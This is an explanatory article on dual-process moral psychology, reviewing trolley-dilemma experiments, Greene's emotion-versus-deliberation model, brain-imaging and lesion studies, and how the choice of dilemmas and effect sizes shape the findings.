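# Dual-process moral psychology: how deliberation affects human moral verdicts, and what that predicts for machines

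## Sacrificial dilemmas and the two kinds of thinking

Dual-process moral psychology explains moral judgments by two kinds of thinking, one quick and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. In 2001, the American psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues proposed its best-known theory, that intuition tends to favour respect for rights and duties, while deliberation tends to favour whatever does the most good overall. Psychologists have since tested the idea mostly by giving volunteers short life-and-death stories and varying how much the volunteers can deliberate about them. The results bear on the old question of whether thinking longer about a moral problem changes the answer. That question now also applies to language models, many of which generate reasoning before they answer.

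### Switch and Footbridge

Most of the stories are sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one or a few people would save more people. The standard pair grew out of work by the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson.

In *Switch*, a man standing by a railway sees an empty boxcar rolling out of control towards five people. If he flips a switch, the boxcar will turn onto a side track and kill one person there instead. In *Footbridge*, the man stands on a bridge over the track, next to a large person. If he pushes that person off, the boxcar will kill them, but the collision will slow it enough to save the five. The man cannot sacrifice himself instead because he is too light to stop the boxcar.

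In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 visitors to a website what the man should do in each case. Averaged over the countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in Switch and 51% in Footbridge. Approval was higher for Switch than for Footbridge in all 42 countries. The percentages are less reliable than this ordering because the visitors selected themselves. Among the roughly 20,000 who described themselves in a survey, three quarters were men and three quarters were younger than 32.

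Other samples show how much approval can vary. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, used a version of Switch in which a person aboard the runaway train diverts it, and asked 6,842 people whether this was permissible. *Tapped out or barely tapped?* (2019) compared a standard sample of online survey workers with a sample of inexperienced ones.

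| Sample | Approve in Switch | Approve in Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, average of 42 countries | 81% | 51% |
| Klein and colleagues | 71% | 17% |
| The 2007 study that Klein and colleagues repeated | 89% | 11% |
| *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, standard sample | 74% | 26% |
| *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, inexperienced sample | 83% | 22% |

Approval of the push ranges from 11% to 51%, so no single figure can be treated as the normal rate. Wording and age probably account for some of the spread. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that approval in cases like Footbridge has reached about 45 to 60% among people born after 1990. But the gap between the two cases appears in every row.

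That gap is puzzling because the choice in both cases is between one death and five. Someone who cared only about the number of deaths would approve both acts, and someone who held that killing an innocent person is always wrong would reject both. Neither principle explains why someone would approve the switch but reject the push. Yet the averages from the 42-country study imply that at least 30 in every 100 visitors did so, because each visitor judged both cases.

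The cases do differ in two other ways. The death in Footbridge is the means of saving the five, whereas in Switch it is a side effect, since the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty. Many philosophers think this difference matters. The doctrine of double effect, which permits some harms as side effects that it forbids as means, has a long history in the ethics of war and medicine. The other difference is that Footbridge involves personal force, since the agent has to push the victim.

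A third case, *Loop*, helps to separate the effect of the push from the effect of using a person as a means. The side track curves back towards the five, so that only the one person's body stops the boxcar, but the man still just flips a switch. Awad and colleagues found 72% approval for Loop, closer to Switch than to Footbridge. This suggests that the push lowers approval more than the use of a person as a means does, although people disagree about whether the death in Loop is really intended. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tested personal force directly in 45 countries. Requiring personal force lowered acceptability ratings of trolley cases, on a nine-point scale, by about 0.6 points in Western countries, 0.9 in Eastern ones and 1.1 in Southern ones.

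Few people would say that muscular effort matters morally, yet it affects their verdicts. This is one reason psychologists looked for an explanation in how people think as well as in the principles they hold. Greene proposes that the thought of pushing someone sets off a strong emotional response that the thought of flipping a switch does not.

### What the verdicts are called, and what they leave open

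Psychologists name the two verdicts after theories in moral philosophy. Approving the sacrifice is a *utilitarian verdict* (some researchers say "consequentialist"), because utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone. Rejecting it is a *deontological verdict*, because deontological theories judge an act by its own nature, in particular by whether it respects people's rights and the agent's duties.

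The terms "utilitarian" and "deontological" are labels for verdicts. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, follows Greene in classing a verdict by the kind of theory that would most naturally justify it, whatever led the person to give it. Bago and colleagues add that the labels match the philosophical theories only loosely, because some deontological rules would allow the killing in Switch. A person can therefore give a "utilitarian" verdict that many deontologists share. Kahane and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, think it unlikely that ordinary people use anything resembling an explicit moral theory.

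A deeper problem is that very different states of mind can lead to the same answer. Gawronski and Ng (2024) illustrate this in *Beyond Trolleyology* with psychopathy, a personality trait marked by callousness. People who score high on it give more utilitarian verdicts than people who score low, probably because they mind less about harming one person, rather than because they care more about the welfare of the many. A yes-or-no question can't distinguish these motives, because either one can lead someone to approve the sacrifice.

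Rejecting the sacrifice is just as ambiguous. In the standard cases the deontological option is always to do nothing, so a person who dislikes intervening in general will look like a person with firm principles. Gawronski and Ng propose a reversed Footbridge to distinguish the two. A man is already falling from the bridge into the path of the trolley, where his body would save the five, and a bystander could catch his arm. A bystander who respects the duty to protect the man would catch him, while one who dislikes intervening would let him fall, just as they would refuse to push him in the original case.

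Social pressure may also play a part. Awad and colleagues point to earlier findings that people have less trust in those who endorse such sacrifices and are less willing to choose them as partners. They reasoned that these reactions should matter most where people cannot easily replace lost friends. In the 23 countries with data on how easily people form new relationships, approval of the push was higher where forming them was easier (a correlation of 0.64, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A correlation between countries cannot show why any individual rejects the sacrifice, but this one is consistent with some people rejecting it partly because approving it looks bad.

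Kahane (2015) argues in *Sidetracked by trolleys* that utilitarian verdicts may involve very little concern for the greater good, because they lack essential features of a utilitarian outlook and ordinary moral notions explain them better. In the same year, Kahane, Everett and colleagues reported four experiments in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*. People who approved more sacrifices showed no more impartial concern for others outside these dilemmas, even after the researchers controlled for antisocial attitudes.

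Bago and colleagues found similar evidence when they gave their participants a questionnaire on utilitarian attitudes. Approval of sacrifices correlated at 0.40 to 0.45 with the part about harming some people for the benefit of others, but only at 0.05 to 0.20 with the part about helping everyone impartially. The second correlation is weak but not absent, and other researchers maintain that sacrificial verdicts do reflect some real concern for outcomes. So if thinking longer leads to more utilitarian verdicts in the deliberation experiments, participants may have come to care more about the five, or they may have become less reluctant to harm the one.

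### Intuition and deliberation

Psychologists usually distinguish the two kinds of thinking by speed, effort and the use of working memory, the small store in which people hold and rearrange information for a few seconds. *Intuitive processing*, such as recognising a friend's face, is fast and effortless and makes little use of working memory. *Deliberation*, such as counting backwards from 200 in sevens, is slow and effortful and depends on working memory. Many sources call the two Type 1 and Type 2, or System 1 and System 2. Some add that intuitive processing is unconscious and deliberation conscious.

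These marks often occur together, but they need not. Someone torn between two strong feelings may take a long time to answer without reasoning at all, and someone who worked out their view years ago may answer in a second. Prior reasoning of this kind is a real concern with such famous cases, since 57% of the 7,176 people Klein and colleagues asked already knew the trolley problem. The effort behind a judgment doesn't reliably show which considerations it rests on either. Noticing that five is more than one takes hardly any working memory, so a concern for numbers could in principle be as immediate as horror at pushing someone. A person can also deliberate at length about rights and end up more firmly opposed to pushing.

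The marks matter because each experimental method acts on only some of them. A deadline limits time, whereas a second task, such as remembering a string of digits, occupies working memory. If the two methods give different results, one may have failed, or they may have interfered with different aspects of thinking.

### How to read an effect size

Most of the experiments compare two groups, and researchers often report the difference as *Hedges' g*, which is measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average). Suppose 100 people who had time to reflect give a sacrifice an average rating of 5.2 out of 9, 100 hurried people give it 4.8, and the standard deviation in each group is 2. Then g is (5.2 − 4.8) / 2 = 0.2, ignoring a slight correction for sample size. By convention that is a small effect, roughly equivalent to a rise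 from 50% to 59% approval if the verdicts were yes or no. The *95% confidence interval* is the range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data, and here it runs from about −0.08 to 0.48. It includes zero, so reflection may have made no difference. With 1,000 people in each group, the same g would have an interval from 0.11 to 0.29, which excludes zero. A *pooled estimate* is an average of the effects from many studies that gives more weight to the more precise ones. Rehren pooled 68 studies that had encouraged or hindered deliberation, with a total of 14,003 participants, and counted effects in the utilitarian direction as positive. The pooled g was 0.06 (interval 0.00 to 0.12), roughly equivalent to a rise from 50% to just under 53% approval. By comparison, the gap between Switch and Footbridge in the data of Klein and colleagues is 1.35 on a nearly identical measure.

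### Change, direction and improvement

There are three separate questions about deliberation: whether it changes moral verdicts, whether it makes them more utilitarian, and whether it makes them better. Evidence on one may not answer the others. Suppose 100 people judge Footbridge immediately and again after a few minutes' thought, and ten switch from no to yes while ten switch from yes to no. Twenty people have changed their verdicts, but the approval rate is the same, so a researcher who compared only the two rates would miss the changes. Tracking each person's answers would reveal them, but the researcher would still have to show that deliberation was the cause, since some people answer differently just because they are asked twice.

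Direction is easier to measure than quality, because researchers only need to count utilitarian verdicts with and without deliberation. The count doesn't measure quality unless we assume that the utilitarian verdict is correct, which moral philosophers have not settled. Testing whether deliberation improves moral judgment therefore requires another standard. Two possible standards are whether people judge similar cases more consistently and whether their verdicts depend less on details they would call irrelevant if asked. By either standard, people's judgment could improve after deliberation even if they approved the push as often as before.

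## Greene's model and the brain evidence behind it

Greene's theory began with the idea that Footbridge provokes a stronger emotion than Switch. It grew into an account of how people get from reading a dilemma to giving a verdict.

### From the story to the verdict

When someone reading Footbridge imagines shoving the stranger off the bridge, they feel a sudden aversion to doing it. This alarm-like response comes without effort and favours only one answer. The reader also compares the outcomes and sees that pushing would leave one person dead instead of five, which conflicts with the aversion. To approve the push, they have to keep the comparison in mind and override the aversion, which takes the kind of mental control people use to resist a habit. Most readers don't do this, so they reject the push. In Switch, the thought of flipping a switch provokes only a weak aversion, so the comparison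 usually determines the verdict.

Greene's group likened the conflict to the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. When the word "red" is printed in green ink, saying "green" is hard because people read the word automatically and must hold back the answer it suggests.

The model combines three claims, which could be true or false separately. The first is that emotional responses support deontological verdicts, so anything that dulls the response to harming someone should make people more utilitarian. The second is that deliberation supports utilitarian verdicts, so hurrying or distracting people should lead them to give fewer of these verdicts. The third is that the emotional answer comes first and people must correct it to reach a utilitarian verdict. Psychologists call this third claim the *corrective model*, or sometimes "default-interventionist"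 or "sequential". It predicts that most people who end up approving the push were inclined to reject it a moment earlier.

Evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the others. Emotion may hold people back from pushing even if they can see without effort that five deaths are worse than one. In that case the claim about emotion would be true and the claim about deliberation false. The two kinds of processing could also start together and compete, in which case a utilitarian verdict would require deliberation but would not replace an earlier answer. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, complain that the theory is hard to refute because it never specified whether the two processes race or run in sequence. Greene revised the claim about order in 2023.

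A dual-process theory need not include any of these claims. The lecture notes *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* describe a version with only two processes, one of which requires less attention and working memory than the other. To predict anything about dilemmas, its supporters have to assume that the more demanding process produces the utilitarian verdicts, but they need not assume anything about emotion.

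Greene's model and the brain evidence concern how people reach moral verdicts. In their 2001 paper, Greene and his colleagues expressly declined to say which verdicts are right, although Greene later argued that utilitarian ones deserve more trust.

### Scanning people while they judge

The first evidence came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen to estimate roughly which parts of the brain are more active. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001) ran two experiments with nine participants each. Each participant considered 60 dilemmas in the scanner and judged the proposed action in each one "appropriate" or "inappropriate".

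Two coders had sorted the moral dilemmas into personal and impersonal ones. In a *personal dilemma*, the agent directly inflicts serious bodily harm on a particular person. Examples were Footbridge, taking one person's organs to give to five others, and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The impersonal dilemmas included a version of Switch, keeping the money from a lost wallet, and voting for a policy that would probably cause more deaths than its alternatives. A third set contained practical questions with no moral content, such as which of two coupons to use at a shop.

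The medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus were more active during personal dilemmas than during the other two types. Earlier studies had linked all three areas to emotion. Areas linked to working memory, in the right middle frontal gyrus and the parietal lobes, were less active. The second experiment replicated these results except in the middle frontal gyrus. It also recorded response times, which seemed to show people overriding an emotional response. A later reanalysis traced that pattern to particular dilemmas.

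These scans provide only indirect evidence, mainly on the claim about emotion. They compared brain activity between types of dilemma, not between verdicts, so they could not show that people who rejected the push used different brain areas from people who approved it. The two types also differed in more than personal harm. For example, nobody dies in the dilemma about keeping the money from a wallet.

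Greene, Nystrom and colleagues (2004), in *The Neural Bases of Cognitive Conflict and Control in Moral Judgment*, compared brain activity across personal dilemmas. Some of these are easy, because almost everyone rejects the act at once. Others are difficult, such as the crying baby dilemma, in which the only way to save a group of townspeople is to kill a baby whose crying would give them away. Difficult dilemmas produced more activity than easy ones in the anterior cingulate cortex, which many neuroscientists think detects conflict, and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people reason abstractly and control their responses. Several frontal and parietal areas, including parts of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, were more active when people gave utilitarian verdicts than when they gave non-utilitarian ones.

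The second comparison is the better evidence for the claim about deliberation. But as Quinlan and Cohen point out, the 2004 paper did not report the matching result, more activity in emotional areas when people rejected the harm. It even reported that activity in a posterior cingulate area, one of those the 2001 study had linked to emotion, was associated with utilitarian verdicts. Greene's group responded that this challenged the "overly simple view" that utilitarian judgment is all cognition and non-utilitarian judgment all emotion, but did not necessarily undermine the theory.

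People who approve of smothering a baby are going against a strong inclination, and the extra activity in control areas may reflect that effort, whatever the content of the verdict. Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, argued that the proposed tie between controlled processing and utilitarian judgment rests on a misinterpretation of the evidence. The scans alone cannot show whether control supports cost-benefit reasoning in particular or any verdict that people find hard to give.

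### Reverse inference

Both studies rely on *reverse inference*, which means inferring a mental process from activity in a brain area. For example, if emotion activates an area, researchers take activity there as a sign of emotion. This inference is weak if other processes activate the same area.

A made-up example shows how weak the inference from brain activity to emotion is. Suppose that half of all tasks involve emotion, and that an area is active in 80% of the emotional tasks and 60% of the others. Out of 100 tasks, 40 emotional and 30 unemotional ones will activate the area. Seeing it active raises the probability of emotion only from 50% to 57% (40 out of 70). If 10% of the unemotional tasks activated it instead, the probability would rise to 89% (40 out of 45). The strength of the inference depends on how selective the area is, and the areas in Greene's studies are not very selective.

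| Area | Result | Greene's original interpretation | Other possible reasons for the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medial frontal, posterior cingulate and angular gyri | More active in personal dilemmas (2001) | Emotion | Imagining events that are not present |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | More active in difficult personal dilemmas (2004) | Conflict between emotion and reasoning | Checking for errors |
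| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | More active in difficult personal dilemmas and for utilitarian verdicts (2004) | Abstract reasoning and control | Working memory and decisions of many kinds |

Quinlan and Cohen draw on a critique by the philosopher Colin Klein, who called the imaging results "an extremely weak test" of the theory for this reason. They also think that Greene's group has reinterpreted unexpected results too freely. When a brain area turns out to have a different function, or an unpredicted area is active, they say the group adds to the theory instead of counting the result against it.

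Greene and Young (2020), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision-Making*, concede that they know of no brain area devoted to morality. They also concede that most of the areas labelled "emotional" in the 2001 study belong to the default mode network, which people use to remember the past and imagine future or hypothetical events. On this view, personal dilemmas make people picture the scene more vividly, and the 2001 scans recorded that picturing rather than the emotion itself.

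They reply that picturing the scene helps produce the emotion. They cite experiments by Amit and Greene (2012), in which people with a more visual style of thinking gave fewer utilitarian verdicts in personal dilemmas, and disrupting people's visual imagery led them to give more. This fits the revised account, though a critic could fairly say that the 2001 data did not predict it.

Their better reply is to cite studies that measure emotion independently. In a 2014 experiment by Amitai Shenhav and Greene, activity in the amygdala, a small structure important for emotional learning, rose and fell with people's own reports of how they felt about a harmful act. It also predicted deontological verdicts. The researchers therefore did not have to infer the participants' feelings from the scan alone.

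The same experiment suggested a role for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. This area was most active when people judged what to do all things considered, and less active when they reported only their feelings or assessed only the consequences. Greene and Young conclude that the amygdala supplies the initial aversion and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex weighs it against the greater good. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, considered its precise function still unsettled.

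Drug studies go further than brain scans because they change people's emotional responses and then measure their moral verdicts. Greene and Young report that citalopram, an antidepressant that increases emotional reactivity in the short term, made people more deontological, while the anti-anxiety drug lorazepam made them more utilitarian. Both results fit Greene's claim that emotion drives deontological verdicts, and neither depends on reverse inference from a scan.

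### Patients with blunted emotions

People who have lost much of their social emotion to brain damage provide a similar test. If emotion holds people back from pushing, these patients should approve of the push more often. If emotion merely follows a judgment already made, the loss should make no difference.

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) reports on six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. The damage came from a burst aneurysm in four patients and from the removal of a tumour in two. Their general intelligence was largely intact, but all six had weak bodily reactions to disturbing pictures. A psychologist who did not know the researchers' hypotheses rated their empathy, embarrassment and guilt as impaired, severely in most cases. The researchers compared the patients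 with twelve healthy people and twelve people with damage to other parts of the brain.

The participants answered 50 questions of the form "Would you do this in order to achieve that?", most of them from Greene's set. The patients answered normally in the 18 non-moral and 11 impersonal cases, but in the 21 personal dilemmas they said yes more often than either comparison group.

The researchers then divided the personal dilemmas by how much the comparison groups agreed. Eight were *low-conflict*, such as abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The patients rejected all eight acts, as did nearly everyone else. The other 13 were *high-conflict*, such as smothering one's baby to save a number of people. In all 13, a larger share of the patients approved than of either comparison group. Their odds of approval (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) were 4.7 times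 those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the group with other brain damage. If 40% of healthy people approved of an act, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 76% of the patients approved.

The low-conflict cases rule out the simplest alternative, that the patients no longer cared whom they hurt. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the ordinary rules against harming people and in favour of saving more of them. Without a strong aversion to the harm, they more often followed the rule about saving more people.

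The study had only six patients, and their difference from the healthy group only just reached statistical significance. But other papers report similar results. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that such patients choose the utilitarian option more often in personal dilemmas, decide faster and sweat less while deciding. Their speed suggests that they had less aversion to override, since reaching these verdicts through extra effort should have made them slower. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists similar verdicts among people with frontal brain injuries and people with a form of dementia that blunts emotion.

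Critics argued that the same patients were a problem for the theory. According to Quinlan and Cohen, the damage affected a forward part of the prefrontal cortex that Greene's group had linked to utilitarian verdicts in 2004. If that part were needed for such verdicts, the patients should have given fewer of them. Greene answered that the damage had removed the emotional response, leaving no conflict to overcome, and that the part needed for cost-benefit reasoning had survived. The critics were not persuaded, because the 2004 study had not tied the surviving part specifically to utilitarian verdicts in difficult dilemmas. Shenhav and Greene's later experiment found more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex when people had to consider only the consequences, which helps Greene's case a little.

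A second difficulty is that these patients may not simply lack emotion. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. Patients with this kind of damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do, which looks like too much emotion rather than too little. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that altered emotional responsiveness is too simple an explanation for both results. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage reduces concern for others but also weakens control over anger, and that only the game provokes anger. That is plausible, but it means the claim about emotion has to specify which emotions it covers.

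The patient results are good evidence that an aversion to harming people supports deontological verdicts. They are much weaker evidence about deliberation, because although the patients needed some ability to compare outcomes, nobody varied how hard they thought. The study also provides no evidence about which response comes first, since each patient gave only one answer to each question.

### Actions and outcomes instead of emotion and reason

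An obvious weakness of Greene's contrast between emotion and reason is that people who want to save the five also care about them. Reasoning can establish that five is more than one, but it doesn't explain why anyone should care about that. Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, and Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, separately proposed a version of the theory that avoids this problem. Both borrowed a distinction from reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from reward and punishment.

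*Model-free* learning attaches a value directly to a type of action, according to how it has turned out before. After each experience, the learner moves the stored value part of the way towards the latest result:

new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

Suppose a child starts with no feelings about pushing people, so the value of pushing is 0. Each push ends in tears and a scolding, a result worth −10, and the learning rate is 0.2. The value is −2 after one push, −3.6 after two and about −4.9 after three. Years later the thought of pushing someone still feels bad, even when the push would do some good, because the stored value doesn't include what that push would lead to.

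In *model-based* evaluation, the person uses their understanding of cause and effect to predict the outcome of each option, then compares the outcomes. In Footbridge, they predict one death if they push and five if they do not. This takes more computation but can work in situations the person has never encountered.

In Footbridge, the learned negative value of pushing conflicts with the predicted outcome, which favours the act. Switch produces hardly any conflict because few people have learned to associate flipping switches with harm. Ayars (2016) explains that the conflict is between valuing outcomes and valuing actions, and that emotion may be present on both sides.

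This version makes many of the same predictions as Greene's. Both predict more approval in Switch, and both suggest that hurrying or distracting people will reduce utilitarian verdicts, since working out consequences takes effort. But their predictions differ in at least three ways.

If emotion opposes the push and reason favours it, a drug that dulled all feelings equally should increase approval. On the learning account, the drug would also weaken concern for the five, so approval might not change. The 2007 patient study does not show which account is right, because the patients may have lost their aversion to the act while keeping some concern for the outcome.

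Second, the learning account implies that a person's aversion to pushing depends on their history. Someone who grew up playing a sport full of harmless shoving should have less aversion to the push in Footbridge than someone who was always punished for shoving. The aversion should also arise when a push is plainly harmless, for instance if the figure on the bridge is a dummy. Greene's original proposal, that personal harm sets off an alarm, does not require either result.

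The third difference concerns imagination. If vividly picturing the victim triggers the emotional response against pushing, people who cannot do this should be more willing to push, but they should be less willing if people need imagination to work out the outcomes. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, tested patients with damage to the hippocampus, which people need to imagine scenes and events. These patients approved of the utilitarian options significantly less often than the comparison group, and their skin conductance indicated greater emotional arousal.

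That result favours the learning account. Greene and Young call it surprising but argue that it fits the dual-process theory, because patients who cannot fully imagine the scenario may fall back on their feelings about the type of act. This is close to adopting the rival explanation, and they describe Cushman and Crockett's proposal as an important development. They also note that another study of patients with memory loss found no such difference, so the evidence is not secure.

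The learning account does not explain everything about the trolley cases. The action and the death toll are the same in Loop and Switch, yet people approve less often in Loop, where the victim's body stops the boxcar. Crockett adds a third, Pavlovian system that responds to rewards and punishments by reflex, and thinks deontological verdicts probably come from several systems interacting.

More recent work also casts doubt on the idea that people must rely on one kind of evaluation or the other. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026), in *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, asked people how they had reached their decisions in realistic dilemmas. Reliance on rules and reliance on cost-benefit reasoning were independent, so people who reported more of one did not necessarily report less of the other. The same was true of intuition and deliberation. People may not know how they decide, but these reports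 fit a process that combines both kinds of value better than one in which a single system takes over.

The learning account has most trouble explaining what makes an aversion moral. People learn to dislike many actions, such as touching a hot pan, without coming to think them wrong. Little direct evidence supports the account's most distinctive prediction, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgments. A history of bad results also does not by itself explain why people condemn a deliberate shove more than an accidental one.

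## How the choice of dilemmas shapes the results

Psychologists compare personal with impersonal dilemmas to learn about two kinds of situation, but their participants judge only particular stories. Greene's group had to write dozens of these stories because brain scans are too noisy for a comparison of Switch and Footbridge alone. Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, recalls that the group did not know which features of the two cases mattered and "hazarded a guess". They defined a personal dilemma as one that involves serious bodily harm to a particular victim and in which the agent does not merely deflect an existing threat. Their results therefore depended partly on that guess and partly on the stories they happened to write.

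### Dilemmas as a sample

The stories in an experiment are a sample, just as the participants are. Many analyses account for chance in who took part but treat the stories as fixed, as if any other stories of the same kind would have given the same averages.

Suppose that approval rates vary from story to story with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that personal and impersonal dilemmas do not differ on average. If a researcher picks five of each at random, the choice of stories alone gives the difference between the two averages a standard deviation of √(20²/5 + 20²/5), or about 12.6 points. About three in ten such studies would find a gap of 13 points or more, even though no general difference exists. Recruiting 10,000 participants would not fix this, because they would all judge the same ten stories, and the accidental gap would only be estimated more precisely. Using 50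 stories of each kind would reduce the standard deviation from 12.6 points to 4.

An *item effect* is a result caused by particular dilemmas in a set rather than by the kind of dilemma they represent. Two unusual dilemmas can be enough to produce one. Suppose 100 people judge ten personal dilemmas. Eight are real dilemmas that split opinion evenly, and people take six seconds to give either answer. The other two describe acts that everyone rejects in two seconds.

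| Dilemmas | Yes answers | Average time for yes | No answers | Average time for no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight real dilemmas | 400 | 6.0 seconds | 400 | 6.0 seconds |
| Two easy cases | 0 | none | 200 | 2.0 seconds |
| All ten together | 400 | 6.0 seconds | 600 | 4.7 seconds |

Over the whole set, approving a personal harm seems to take 1.3 seconds longer than rejecting it, yet approval was not slower in any single dilemma. Researchers can detect this discrepancy with an *item analysis*, in which they average the answers to each dilemma and then compare the dilemmas instead of the people.

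### The response times of 2001

In the second experiment of Greene's first study, people who called a personal harm "appropriate" took longer to answer than people who called it "inappropriate". There was no such difference for impersonal dilemmas. Greene's group took the delay as a sign that people who approved had first overridden an emotional response. For eight years, this was the main behavioural evidence for dual-process theory.

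In 2009, Jonathan McGuire, Robyn Langdon, Max Coltheart and Catriona Mackenzie reanalysed the same data dilemma by dilemma. As Quinlan and Cohen describe, their reanalysis found a few personal dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of participants had approved of the act. When McGuire and his colleagues removed these, the predicted pattern disappeared, because it had come from participants quickly rejecting those acts. The only remaining difference was that people took longer over personal dilemmas than over impersonal ones, whichever answer they gave.

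Greene fully accepted this. He wrote that the effect was an artifact, that the response times did not support his theory, and that the reanalysis was "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work". He also disclosed that his collaborator Liane Young had already found the problem in a similar reanalysis.

McGuire and colleagues concluded that the evidence no longer supported the personal/impersonal distinction or the dual-process theory. Greene replied that these are separate ideas. According to the theory, something about Footbridge provokes a strong emotional response, and that could be true even if "personal" describes that feature poorly. Conversely, the distinction could in principle be sound and the theory false, if a single process weighed all three marks of a personal harm along with the number of lives saved.

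Greene is right about the logic, but the response times still don't support his theory. As he acknowledged, the theory predicts slower approval in the dilemmas that divide people, and those dilemmas showed no difference. His stronger argument was that later evidence avoids the flaw. The 2007 patient study found more approval among the patients in all 13 of its high-conflict dilemmas, so a few odd stories cannot explain the result. A 2008 experiment by his own group used only high-conflict dilemmas and found that a distracting task slowed utilitarian verdicts, an effect that also appeared in an analysis by item.

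The dilemmas that remain after removing the easy cases may still be flawed. Quinlan and Cohen report that five professional philosophers judged that only 48% of the personal dilemmas and 45% of the impersonal ones in a set adapted from Greene's offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option. If so, researchers had been mislabelling about half the answers as "utilitarian" or "deontological".

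A better design is to write each story in two versions. Adam Moore, Brian Clark and Michael Kane did this in 2008 with 24 scenarios. In one, a submarine crew is running out of air, and someone can save them by opening a hatch that will crush an unconscious crewmate. The person shoves the hatch open in the personal version and releases it with a switch in the impersonal one. The two versions were almost equal in length, and each participant saw only one of them. If a scenario is odd, the oddity affects both versions and largely cancels out. Participants approved of the killing less often in the personal versions, and this difference held up when Moore's group analysed the results by scenario. But they answered the personal versions faster than the impersonal ones, the reverse of what McGuire and colleagues found in Greene's set. Differences in length and complexity between Greene's stories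 may account for the reversal.

### What else differs between dilemmas

Moore's scenarios were matched on most features, but most sets of dilemmas are not, and even famous dilemmas of the same kind can differ in several ways at once. Footbridge and the crying baby dilemma both count as personal, but the man on the bridge would live if nobody pushed him, while the baby will die anyway if the soldiers find the hiding place. The person who smothers the baby also saves their own life, and the townspeople hiding with them may far outnumber the five people on the track.

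*The Influence of Situational Factors in Sacrificial Dilemmas on Utilitarian Moral Judgments* (Klenk, 2021) combined results from 53 articles to estimate how much such details matter. The table gives the effects most relevant to the choice of dilemmas. A minus sign means fewer utilitarian verdicts.

| Feature of the dilemma or the set | Effect (g) | Studies | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent must use personal force | −1.27 | 4 | 663 |
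| The agent acts on the threat instead of on the victim | +0.83 | 2 | 179 |
| The victim would otherwise survive | −0.75 | 1 | 113 |
| The person judging is among those saved | +0.72 | 1 | 120 |
| The agent intends the harm | −0.69 | 1 | 36 |
| The person judging is close to those saved | +0.59 | 5 | 997 |
| A case like Footbridge comes before one like Switch | −0.45 | 5 | 1,042 |
| The person judging is the one sacrificed | −0.11 | 1 | 122 |

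Nearly all of these are larger than the effects researchers hope to find when they hurry or distract people. Rehren's pooled estimate for such experiments was 0.06, and it was still not significant when he kept only the personal dilemmas. If two sets of dilemmas differ even slightly in, say, how often the victim would have died anyway, that difference could easily hide an effect of deliberation or produce a false one.

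The individual figures are less reliable than the general point. Four of the eight rest on a single study. Klenk also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor significant results, which inflates averages. The estimates are also hard to reconcile. His pooled figure for the whole gap between cases like Switch and cases like Footbridge is 0.40, although personal force, only one of the differences between them, supposedly has an effect three times as large. And many of the effects may not extend beyond personal dilemmas. Of the 53 articles, 16 found an effect across both kinds of dilemma, 21 found one only in personal dilemmas, and 16 tested only personal dilemmas.

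The table omits two other features. One is whether the dilemma is plausible. A reader who doubts that a man's body would stop a trolley will expect pushing him to result in six deaths instead of one, and may reject the push on purely utilitarian grounds. The other is whether the utilitarian answer requires the agent to act, as it does in nearly all the standard dilemmas. Later models try to separate reluctance to act from respect for rules.

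### Personal force in 45 countries

The best evidence on any single feature comes from the multi-country study by Bago and colleagues, who repeated two of Greene's experiments on personal force and intention. They registered their analysis in advance, which leaves little room for the selective reporting that may have inflated Klenk's figures. The 27,502 participants each judged one trolley dilemma and one about a speedboat and people drowning in the sea, rating the sacrifice from 1 to 9.

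The researchers had to exclude 80.6% of the sample from their main analysis, most often because participants already knew dilemmas of this kind, as 53% did. Others had failed attention checks, found the material confusing or had technical problems. Exclusions on this scale could have distorted the results, but the effect of personal force remained when the researchers added back the people who knew the dilemmas.

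Personal force lowered ratings in both the speedboat and trolley dilemmas. In the trolley dilemma, the effect was 0.29 standard deviations in Western countries, 0.38 in Eastern ones and 0.51 in Southern ones. These effects are between a quarter and two fifths of the size implied by Klenk's average.

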